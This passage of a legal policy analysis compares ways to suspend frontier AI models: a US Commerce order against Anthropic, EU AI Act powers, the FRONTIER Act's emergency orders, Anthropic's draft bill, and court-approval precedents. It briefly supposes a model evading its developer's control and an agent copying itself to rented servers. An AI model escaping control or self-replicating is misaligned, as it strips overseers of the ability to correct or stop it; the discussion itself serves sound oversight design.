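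The earlier dispute also made the later one look suspicious. When Commerce sent its letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. That doesn't prove that Commerce acted for the Pentagon's reasons, but a regulator that gives no public reasons can't easily dispel the suspicion.

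### Restrictions under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to take steps to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

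The conditions get looser as the measures get more severe. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request safeguards, but it can request a model's withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate", the general condition for all three measures. A court would probably interpret that phrase more strictly, because EU law requires any measure to be proportionate, and the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal if it had never tested the model or tried a milder measure. But legislators elsewhere shouldn't copy the wording, because the most severe measure ought to have the most detailed conditions.

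Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Its procedural regulation lets it reopen the case if the developer breaks those commitments. A similar arrangement ended the June shutdown in the United States, but the company's promises appeared in a letter from a cabinet member. A court, a competitor or the public can more easily hold the parties to a formal EU decision than to such a letter.

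Commitments have drawbacks, though. A company that has agreed to them rarely sues, so courts seldom test whether the Commission had a good case. A developer threatened with withdrawal may also promise more than the law requires just to end the threat.

The European Commission gave itself a faster power in Article 5(3) of the same regulation, 2026/1755. It can impose interim measures, which are temporary restrictions, before it reaches a final finding. These can include stopping a developer from offering a model on the market. The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find a prima facie infringement, meaning that the developer appears, on the evidence so far, to have broken the Act.

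The second condition makes the power depend on fault as well as danger, which brings back the problem of the single ladder. If a developer has met all its duties and its model is still dangerous, the Commission may have no infringement to cite. The Commission might reply that Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to mitigate risks, so a model that remains dangerous is itself evidence of a breach. That argument would often work, but the Commission would have to blame the developer for the danger to justify the pause, and the developer might contest the accusation harder than it would have contested the pause.

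### The legal basis for interim measures

It is unclear whether the Commission could give itself this power. The regulation is an implementing act, a secondary law that the Commission uses to fill in the details of an act passed by the Parliament and the Council. It relies on Article 92(6) of the AI Act, which concerns the arrangements for evaluating models, and Article 101(6), which concerns the procedure and safeguards for imposing fines. Neither article mentions interim measures, and none of the regulation's recitals (the paragraphs that explain its purpose) discusses them.

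A developer would argue that an implementing act can't add a new power. In a 2014 case between the Parliament and the Commission, the Court of Justice held that such an act may give further detail but may not supplement or amend the law it implements. EU legislators normally use an express provision to give the Commission the power to order interim measures, as they did in Regulation 1/2003 on competition and in the Digital Services Act. The AI Act has no such provision, and the omission looks deliberate.

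The Commission has a good argument for temporary restrictions in *Camera Care* (1980). A British camera shop wanted urgent help against a manufacturer that had stopped supplying it, and the competition rules of the time didn't mention interim measures. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them anyway, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the Commission request the withdrawal of a model, so a temporary restriction could be a smaller step within that power. But the Court was interpreting a power that legislators had granted, whereas the AI Office would be relying on a rule that the Commission wrote about itself.

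Article 5(3) sets no time limit on interim measures, whereas competition law and the Digital Services Act both require them to last for a specified period. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but doesn't mention interim measures ordered under the later regulation. To fine a developer that ignored one, the Commission would have to present its order as an Article 93 measure or base the fine on the underlying breach.

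As with an access decision, a developer can immediately challenge an interim measure in the EU's General Court and ask the court's president to suspend it temporarily. In July 2001, for example, the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to license competitors to use its system for dividing up the German market. The court's president suspended the order in August, and the Commission eventually withdrew it.

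Italy's data protection authority has also taken an AI service offline without going to court. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had changed its privacy notices and age checks. As in the American case, the company complied at once and negotiated, and the suspension ended before a court could review it.

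### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill discussed in the previous section, would replace improvised orders with a written procedure. Section 8 of the text before the U.S. House would create an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model because of a severe and imminent danger, whether or not the developer has broken a rule.

The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The finding must be in writing and give facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, officials must first apply them to the model in a technical assessment. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

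The order can be much narrower than the June letter. It may apply only to certain users, purposes or channels, or only until a missing safeguard is in place. In the Fable case, Commerce could have restricted the model's cyber functions until Anthropic had installed a better filter, without affecting the hospitals and law firms that used the model for other things.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California does, and an *imminent* one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be near, not the harm. A model that might help someone build a pathogen over the next five years presents a risk today. A judge might read "imminent" more strictly, but Congress could avoid the argument by requiring that serious harm be likely to occur before a court could hear the case.

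The bill also excludes harm from information that people can already get in a similar form, except where the other source is an AI model of the same general kind. Anthropic's main defence in June, that rival models could do the same thing, would fail under this exclusion. The company would have to rely on another clause, which covers only help with a weapon "that is not publicly available", and argue that a rival's public model makes such help publicly available.

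The power covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a disagreement about how much compute a model used could become a dispute over whether the Secretary had any power to act.

Normally the Secretary must warn the developer before suspending a model and give it a chance to repair the problem and be heard. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing when serving the order, and the developer must get a chance to repair the problem promptly afterwards.

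The Secretary may issue a **provisional order** on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding and even without the technical assessment. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can't issue another on the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

A suspension order covers versions of the model that the developer later fine-tunes, compresses or merges with another model, and new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's output. Otherwise, the developer could retrain the model slightly and release it under a new name.

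The developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The developer sees all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary can appoint the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

**The final order** requires the full written finding, and the Secretary can issue it only while the provisional order is in force. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding on the current facts each time. A developer can apply at any point to end the order, and gets an answer within 14 days.

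The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, although congressional committees must receive a copy within three days. The public might therefore learn of a 45-day suspension only from the developer, as it did in June.

### How long a developer waits for a court

Under section 8, no court may review, pause or set aside a provisional order before the Secretary has issued a final one. The only stated exception is for constitutional claims. The table shows what happens to an order if the recipient asks for a hearing on the last possible day and the Secretary uses all the time allowed.

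| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, and it binds the developer at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which the developer can then challenge in court |
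| 55 | Latest date for the court to set a timetable, if the developer sued on day 45 |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A restriction can therefore last up to 45 days before a court may review it on non-constitutional grounds. The developer can shorten this only slightly. A provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary decides on the hearing, so if the developer applies on day *a*, the order ends no later than

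min(45, *a* + 37)

An application on the first day lowers the limit to day 38. After the eighth day, the timing of the application makes no difference.

Court review may also never become available, because the Secretary can let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so if section 8 had been in force and Commerce had used it, the shutdown would have ended before a judge could consider whether the evidence was adequate. Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions court review in its summary of section 8 but not this gap.

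The exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. A developer claiming that an order punishes it for criticising the President would be challenging that order rather than the section. A court would probably still hear the claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to bar constitutional claims. It would be simpler for Congress to add the words "or any order issued under it" to the exception.

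The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must expedite the case. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge pauses it. The judge can set it aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Under this standard, the judge asks whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, and does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. This suits disputes about forecasts, where a judge has little reason to trust her own guess over an expert's. It is less suitable for questions of plain fact, such as whether a model produced working attack code.

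### Whether the wait is lawful, and whether it is wise

The Supreme Court has accepted suspension without a prior hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal inspectors order a mine to stop work immediately if it endangered the public. Congress could also fairly cite *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). Federal officials had seized several shipments of a vitamin supplement because they thought its labelling was misleading, and the manufacturer wanted a judge to review their preliminary finding. The Court held that Congress could bar judicial review at that stage.

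Both laws gave businesses protections that section 8 lacks. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief, had to get an answer within five days, and could then go to court. The supplement company could defend itself in the seizure cases, which the government had to bring in court. A developer under a provisional order waits up to 30 days for a decision by the department that suspended it, and may never see a judge. A court might still uphold the scheme, given the stakes, but it would have to accept weaker protections than in either of those cases.

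The delay is also expensive. Suppose the developer from the previous section, with $20 billion in annual revenue, earns half of it from the suspended model. A mistaken suspension would lose the company about $27 million a day, or $1.2 billion over 45 days, and Section 8 provides no compensation. Suppose also, as in the earlier example of a judge's approval, that 10% of orders are mistaken and a judge would catch half of those. Allowing the developer into court on day 5 would then save an average of about $55 million per order (10% × 50% × $27 million × 40 days).

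A rushed judge, however, might lift a justified order. Legislators could limit this risk by letting the court act early only if the Secretary has no substantial evidence, and by keeping the order in force until the judge rules. The government could still act as quickly as it needs to. Section 8 protects the Secretary's freedom of action for 45 days, but urgency explains only the first few days.

### Which actions the exclusivity clause would stop

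Supporters of section 8 can point to the clause that makes it the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could go straight to court to challenge it. This significant protection is the part of the bill that most directly addresses the June letter.

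The clause's weakness is the phrase "on the ground that", which limits the clause to cases where the government acts wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce justified the June letter by the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, and a future Commerce Secretary could do the same and argue that export law still applies. The Pentagon's designation concerned a supplier's reliability, so the clause would not cover it. A determined administration would choose whichever ground let it avoid section 8's hearing and time limits.

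The developer could answer that the real reason was the model's dangerous abilities, and the court would have to decide which reason was substantial. Lin's ruling shows that judges can question an official explanation when there is evidence of another motive. Congress could make that decision easier by extending the clause to any order that stops a developer from offering a frontier model to the general public, whatever reason the government gives.

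The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include the informal request that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But a company that agrees to such a request is unlikely to sue over it.

### Penalties for disobeying an order

A developer that violates an emergency order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of the violation. In the example above, the suspended model earns $27 million a day, so the company could pay the full penalty and still profit. Other parts of the section would stop this. The Attorney General can ask the court in Washington for an injunction, and the judge must grant it on proof that the developer has violated the order or is about to, without the usual showing of irreparable harm. Wilful violation is also a crime, punishable by prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

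These penalties make the delay in court review more serious. Someone who receives an unlawful order can sometimes disobey it and argue in the enforcement case that it was invalid. Section 8 bars that argument against a final order, and the ban on reviewing provisional orders probably bars it against those orders too. The developer's only safe course is therefore to switch off the model and wait.

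### How the powers compare

| Power | What officials need | Warning first | How long it lasts | When a court can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | A national security ground in export law | None required | Until Commerce lifts it | At once, but only for constitutional claims or a plain excess of power |
| Article 93 request | Necessary and appropriate | Usually at least ten working days to comment | No fixed limit | At once |
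| EU interim measure | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Can be skipped in urgent cases | No fixed limit | At once |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, unless there is no time | At most 45 days | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| FRONTIER Act final order | A full written finding | The developer can have a hearing first | 90 days, renewable | At once |

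The American bill is better than the EU's rules at limiting how long a suspension lasts and stating what must be shown, while the EU's rules are better at letting the developer reach a judge. A legislature could easily adopt all three features.

### The bill's prospects and the argument over it

The bill was still in committee in September, and it lapses if it hasn't passed both chambers by the time the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In December, its realistic routes were inclusion in a larger bill that Congress had to pass before adjourning, or reintroduction in the new Congress.

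People who disagree about the June order support a statute of this kind. Rozenshtein thought the export-control theory plausible, but concluded that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, even after losing its two best models for 18 days. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for that power in an essay shortly before the letter arrived, together with protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

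Kessler took the opposite view at the July hearing, telling a Republican congressman that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. Flexible powers let officials use the June letter against a danger that no AI statute covered. They could also lift the order as soon as they were satisfied, without defending a formal finding. Rules written in 2026 may not suit the dangers of 2030. But the same flexibility allowed Commerce to act in secret against one company, and a written finding would have clarified technical questions about the flaw in Fable.

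Critics of executive power raise a different objection, which better drafting of the finding wouldn't resolve. The President can fire the Secretary of Commerce, who can overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security and runs the department that promotes American business. If the President wants a model made by one of his critics off the market, section 8 gives him a lawful procedure and 45 days. The Center for American Progress warned about this favouritism after the June shutdown.

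That objection is stronger against the provisional order than against the final one. For a final order, the Secretary has to publish reasons, share the evidence and defend the order before a judge. For a provisional order, only the developer, Congress and a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary see the case, in the weeks when a retaliatory suspension would do the most damage. Anthropic's own draft bill proposes the alternative of making the government persuade a judge before it suspends a model.

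## Suspending a model only by court order

Anthropic circulated its draft bill about four months after the government forced the company's two best models off the market. Under the draft, officials would have to convince a judge before they could stop a model. Website regulators in Britain and the EU and factory inspectors in the United States already need a court's approval for their most severe measures, so there is some evidence of how such a requirement works in practice.

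### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published the leaked draft on 16 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. The draft would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

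Much of the evidence would come from outside evaluators, who would register with Commerce and examine each developer periodically. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying the aim was for Commerce to go to court with an independent evaluator's assessment behind it. If the law required that assessment, a lenient evaluator could keep a case from starting.

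Anthropic (2026) had itself warned about lenient evaluators in the policy framework that the draft turns into legislation. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also treated going to court as one safeguard among several. For imminent catastrophic risks, it suggested either fast-tracked lawsuits or provisional measures that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. Reuters mentions no provisional measures in its account of the draft, so the company may have circulated a narrower power than the one it described in June.

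Lawyers would probably argue most about the word "imminent", because a risk has a probability as well as a size. A judge who took it to mean "more likely than not" could suspend a model with a 60% chance of killing 51 people (about 31 expected deaths) but not one with a 10% chance of killing 10,000 (1,000 expected deaths). Congress could avoid this by letting the required probability fall as the possible harm grows.

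Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A court could still order a suspension, because the condition is a risk of harm rather than actual harm, but the judge would have no past disaster to compare with the government's forecast.

### What the critics said

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* pointed out that the bill would regulate Anthropic itself. The company would have to accept costly testing and outside evaluation, but it would also gain a judge's protection against another shutdown like the one in June. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reported that the company called for a transparent and fair statutory process during that shutdown. The draft is consistent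 with that call, but companies often support principles that benefit them.

Lawyers outside the company disagreed about the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In longer comments reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he identified two main weaknesses: the draft gives the government almost no power to write detailed rules, and its emergency power is much more limited than the FRONTIER Act's. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those powers, because a president who disliked a developer could easily abuse them. In July, he had criticised the June order as an improvised response that gave Anthropic no due process (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

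Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, was harsher and called the draft "astonishingly bad". Before reading the full text, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That depends on whether Commerce could lawfully use export controls in June, which no court has decided. If it could, a law that sent it to a judge instead would take away a fast power. If it couldn't, the draft would give the government a power it doesn't have.

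Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes within days. The draft would override some state laws, but Cimino said a new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

### The Senate draft

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have been negotiating a separate bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and no official version appears to have followed. Outsiders know about the bill only from aides and lobbyists.

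Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

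The reports are ambiguous about who would have to go to court over a suspension. Negotiators wanted to involve federal courts when the government tries to block a model, and also to let companies challenge such a decision in court. If the company has to sue, its model is probably already off the market, whereas the model is still running if the government has to bring the case. Reuters said that the senators were still discussing how much power the government would have, so they may not have decided this.

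On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In November, Cruz said he hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Democrats will control that Congress, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

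The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would instead leave the decision with the executive. It would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Waiting for an incident makes the danger much easier to prove, but it means the secretary could not use this power to prevent a first disaster.

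### Blocking a website in Britain

Britain has no statute for suspending AI models, but its Online Safety Act 2023 requires a court order to cut off a website or app. Ofcom can investigate a service, tell it what to fix and fine it without a judge, but must apply to a court for either of two stronger measures. A **service restriction order** requires companies that support the service, such as payment processors and advertising networks, to withdraw that support. An **access restriction order** requires internet providers or app stores to block the service. Ofcom can apply for an access restriction order only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would probably fail to.

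Ofcom normally has to show that the service has broken a duty and is still breaking it. The judge must find the order proportionate to the risk of harm to people in the UK, and must consider the rights of the service's users and of the companies that would carry out the order. If the danger is urgent, Ofcom can ask for an interim order by showing that a breach is likely. An interim order ends on a date the judge sets or when the court decides the full application, whichever comes first.

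Ofcom had not publicly obtained any of these orders by early 2026, although it could enforce the duties on illegal content from March 2025. It came closest in January 2026, when users of X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok by government order on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January and said it could ask a court for restrictions in the most serious cases. A few days later, before Ofcom had applied for an order, X announced new limits on editing photographs of real people.

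The two ministries were faster, but several governments were pressuring X at once, so it is unclear which threat worked. Indonesia and Malaysia both lifted their blocks within about three weeks.

### The EU's last resort for platforms

Under Article 51(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can ask a court to restrict access to an online service temporarily, but only after exhausting its other powers. The breach must still be causing serious harm and involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Before applying to the court, the regulator must demand an action plan from the service's management and give interested parties at least two weeks to comment.

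The restriction lasts four weeks. The judge can let the regulator extend it by four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions set by the judge. Under Article 82, the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can ask the national regulator to start this process after allowing at least 14 working days for comments.

As of early 2026, no regulator appears to have restricted a large platform this way, which is unsurprising given the conditions. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and took two years to reach a decision and fine the company €120 million. An AI regulator that had to exhaust its other powers first might take just as long to act on a model that had become dangerous within weeks.

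A national court may not contradict a Commission decision on the same matter, so if the Commission has already found a breach, the judge can consider whether a restriction is proportionate but can't reopen the finding.

The need for a judge's approval has restrained officials. In July 2023, after riots in France, European Commissioner Thierry Breton said on French radio that the EU could ban platforms that failed to remove hateful posts. Dozens of civil society groups asked him to clarify, and he replied that a temporary suspension was a last resort and a matter for the courts.

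### Factories and mines

American safety law allows a closer comparison, because Congress gave two agencies in the Department of Labor opposite powers over nearly the same problem.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers dangers that could kill or seriously hurt someone before the usual enforcement steps can remove them. An inspector who finds one must warn the workers and the employer, and tell them that he is recommending court action. The Secretary of Labor can then ask a federal district court to order the hazard removed or the workers withdrawn. If the judge acts without hearing from the employer, the order lasts at most five days. Congress considered letting officials shut down dangerous work on their own authority but decided against it, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980).

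Under the Mine Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area immediately, except the people needed to fix it. The inspector doesn't have to show that the operator broke a rule. The operator can apply to an independent review commission within 30 days, but neither the commission nor a court may suspend the order while the case continues.

Mine inspectors use this power routinely, and since 2010 listed mining companies have had to tell investors about each order within four business days. Labor Department lawyers seldom go to court over imminent dangers in other workplaces. Employers usually remove the hazard or the workers once an inspector says he will recommend court action, so the threat may be enough. Officials may also avoid court because it involves lawyers and paperwork.

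The Mine Act provides some support for that second explanation, because it also lets the Secretary ask a court for an injunction against a mine with a pattern of dangerous violations. The department first did this in November 2010, 33 years after Congress passed the act and seven months after an explosion killed 29 men at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. The case was about a different mine owned by the same group, Massey Energy, which decided within weeks to close it. The court power worked quickly once the department used it. The inspectors' faster power had not prevented the explosion at Upper Big Branch, where they had ordered miners out of parts of the mine dozens of times in the previous year, mostly for repeated violations.

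The 1970 act also lets a worker at risk ask a judge to compel the Secretary to act if the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court. Workers at a Pennsylvania meat plant tried this in 2020 over Covid-19. A federal appeals court ended their case in 2023 because the inspector at their plant had found no imminent danger. The court read the act as allowing such a suit only after an inspector has found one and the Secretary has rejected the finding.

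Nobody seems to have measured how often either agency is wrong. Courts tend to uphold a mine inspector's order unless he abused his discretion, so counting overturned orders would miss those that were reasonable but mistaken. Britain had such a case. In 2013 an inspector visited a North Sea oil platform run by Chevron, thought corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck unsafe, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron had the metal tested, and it passed. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that a tribunal could consider the later tests and cancel the notice. American courts reviewing a model's suspension might look only at what officials knew at the time, so a legislature should explicitly allow them to consider later evidence.

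A mine inspector also has an advantage over an AI regulator because he can check methane with a handheld meter, and his order may close one tunnel for a few hours. An AI regulator might have equally direct evidence if a thief were copying a model's weights, but predicting whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes weeks of testing. Suspending the model would also affect every customer.

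### Orders to suppliers

A developer can normally suspend a model by switching off its own service. If it refuses, or has lost control of the model, the regulator might order the cloud company to cut off access to the chips. The British orders against websites similarly bind payment processors and internet providers that have broken no rule.

The argument for asking a judge first is stronger for these orders because a supplier has little reason to risk a fight with the government over one customer's fees. In June 2015, Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard asking them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a website that carried adult advertisements. Both companies stopped within two days, though Dart had no power to order it. After Backpage had gone five months without the two card networks, a federal appeals court found that he had probably violated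 the First Amendment and told the trial court to issue an injunction against him.

Suppliers may also do more than the law requires. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, shortly after the EU sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the cut-off, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after stopping them.

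Cloud companies also have commercial interests in AI. Google rents chips to Anthropic and sells a competing model. A supplier in that position might be glad to comply, or might have encouraged the order. A cloud company may not know which of its rented machines run the suspended model, so it might shut down the customer's whole account. That could stop the developer's other models, delete logs that investigators need, and disable the tools the developer was using to contain the problem.

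Under US federal rules, an injunction against a developer also binds anyone, including a supplier, who has notice of it and actively helps the developer disobey it. A judge who suspended a model could therefore make it risky for a cloud company to keep hosting it, without a separate case against that company.

An order to a supplier is most urgent when the developer can't stop the model, for example because an agent has copied itself to rented servers. In that case, the regulator should be able to order the host to isolate the machines at once, and then ask a judge to confirm the order within a day or two. Isolating the machines would stop the agent without destroying the evidence. If the developer can still act, the regulator should have to go to the developer first.

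English judges have solved some of the practical problems in cases about piracy and counterfeits. In 2017 the High Court ordered internet providers to block illegal streams of Premier League football during matches. The judge approved the criteria for blocking in advance, so the list of servers could change without a return to court for each new address. A similar order could cover a suspended model when it moves to a new host. In a 2018 case about counterfeit goods, the Supreme Court held that a trademark owner who wanted a website blocked had to pay the internet providers' costs of carrying out the order. If the government had to pay cloud companies in the same way, officials would have a reason to request narrow orders.

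### Speed, error and abuse

A court can act within a day when the stakes are high enough. In March 1979 the US government asked a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He granted a temporary ban the next day and a longer one on 26 March, saying that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. The article's author had no access to classified documents and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper had printed similar information. The ban had lasted six months, whereas a provisional order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days.

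The delay in the Anthropic draft would therefore come mostly from the steps before the hearing. An evaluator has up to 72 hours to report, and then Commerce has to write an application that will persuade a judge. An agency could shorten the delay by keeping a draft application ready for each leading model.

How the designs compare on error depends on how much harm a delay allows. The suspended model in the earlier example earned about $27 million a day. Suppose again that 10% of the orders officials want are mistaken and that a judge would catch half of those. Suppose also that the judge takes two days and that a suspension otherwise lasts 45 days. If *d* is the harm that a justified order prevents each day, the average cost of each order is:

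| Design | Cost of mistaken suspensions | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Officials suspend, with no court for 45 days | $122 million | None |
| A judge must approve first | $61 million | 1.8 × *d* |
| Officials suspend, but the order lapses after two days unless a judge confirms it | $63 million | None |

Asking a judge first is better than a 45-day suspension without a court as long as *d* is below about $34 million, which is equivalent to a 3.4% daily chance that the model causes a $1 billion disaster. It is better than a two-day order only if *d* is below $1.5 million, or a 0.15% daily chance of the same disaster. On these figures, the two-day order is better for dangers anywhere near the ones in Anthropic's draft. That order resembles the provisional measures in the company's own framework.

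The calculation assumes that a judge is as willing to end a suspension as to refuse one, which may be optimistic. It also ignores officials who act in bad faith. Even a two-day shutdown could ruin a product launch or frighten away a developer's customers, which might be enough for an official who wanted to punish the company. Requiring a judge's approval first protects companies better against retaliation. If the law lets officials issue a two-day order without that approval, it would at least need to forbid a second order on the same facts.

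Either design protects developers only if officials can't bypass it. The Center for American Progress wants court review of any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses. The Anthropic draft would bar other agencies from suspending models, but the June letter came from Commerce, so the text would also have to stop Commerce from using export controls to suspend them. Courts applying existing law have issued conflicting rulings in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which might reach the Supreme Court, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Sending every suspension to one court in Washington would make such conflicts less likely.

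Officials can also abuse their power by doing nothing. If only Commerce can go to court, an administration friendly with a developer can protect that developer's model by never applying for an order, and no judge will see the evidence. Section 8 has the same weakness, because the decision there also belongs to the commerce secretary. Congress could give evaluators the remedy that the 1970 act gives workers. An evaluator who had reported an imminent risk and heard nothing for a few days could then ask the judge to make Commerce explain itself.

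## Making independent approval more than a formality

A law that requires a judge's approval before a regulator searches a data centre or suspends a model must also specify who the judge is, what officials must prove and how fast the judge must rule. Surveillance law offers the most experience with this kind of approval. American judges have approved secret wiretaps of suspected spies since 1978, British judges have approved most kinds of surveillance warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and both countries publish figures on these approvals.

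### Who approves

The approver must be independent of the investigation. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a warrant signed by the state's attorney general, who was leading the murder investigation. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice similarly ruled against letting Estonian prosecutors authorise access to phone records in their own cases. A senior lawyer inside the AI regulator would lack independence for the same reason.

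An ordinary court is independent, but a judge there might see only one AI application in her career. Judges on a specialist court would learn faster. One such court, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, decides in secret whether agencies may wiretap or search suspected foreign agents. Its 11 members are federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice, and they hear almost entirely from government lawyers, which could make them too trusting. An AI regulator would also probably make too few applications to keep a specialist court busy. It would be simpler to train a few judges within an ordinary court, as Congress arranged for patent cases in a pilot programme that began in 2011.

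A tribunal can include experts as well as lawyers. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, whose members include economists and accountants, can authorise searches for the competition regulator. In 2023 it approved searches of business premises in a suspected cartel but refused one of a private home. The regulator challenged the refusal, and in 2024 the High Court ruled that the tribunal had demanded too much of the regulator. If the tribunal had wrongly approved the search, the resident could not have objected until officials arrived. Higher courts therefore mostly hear challenges to refusals, which tends to push the law towards approval.

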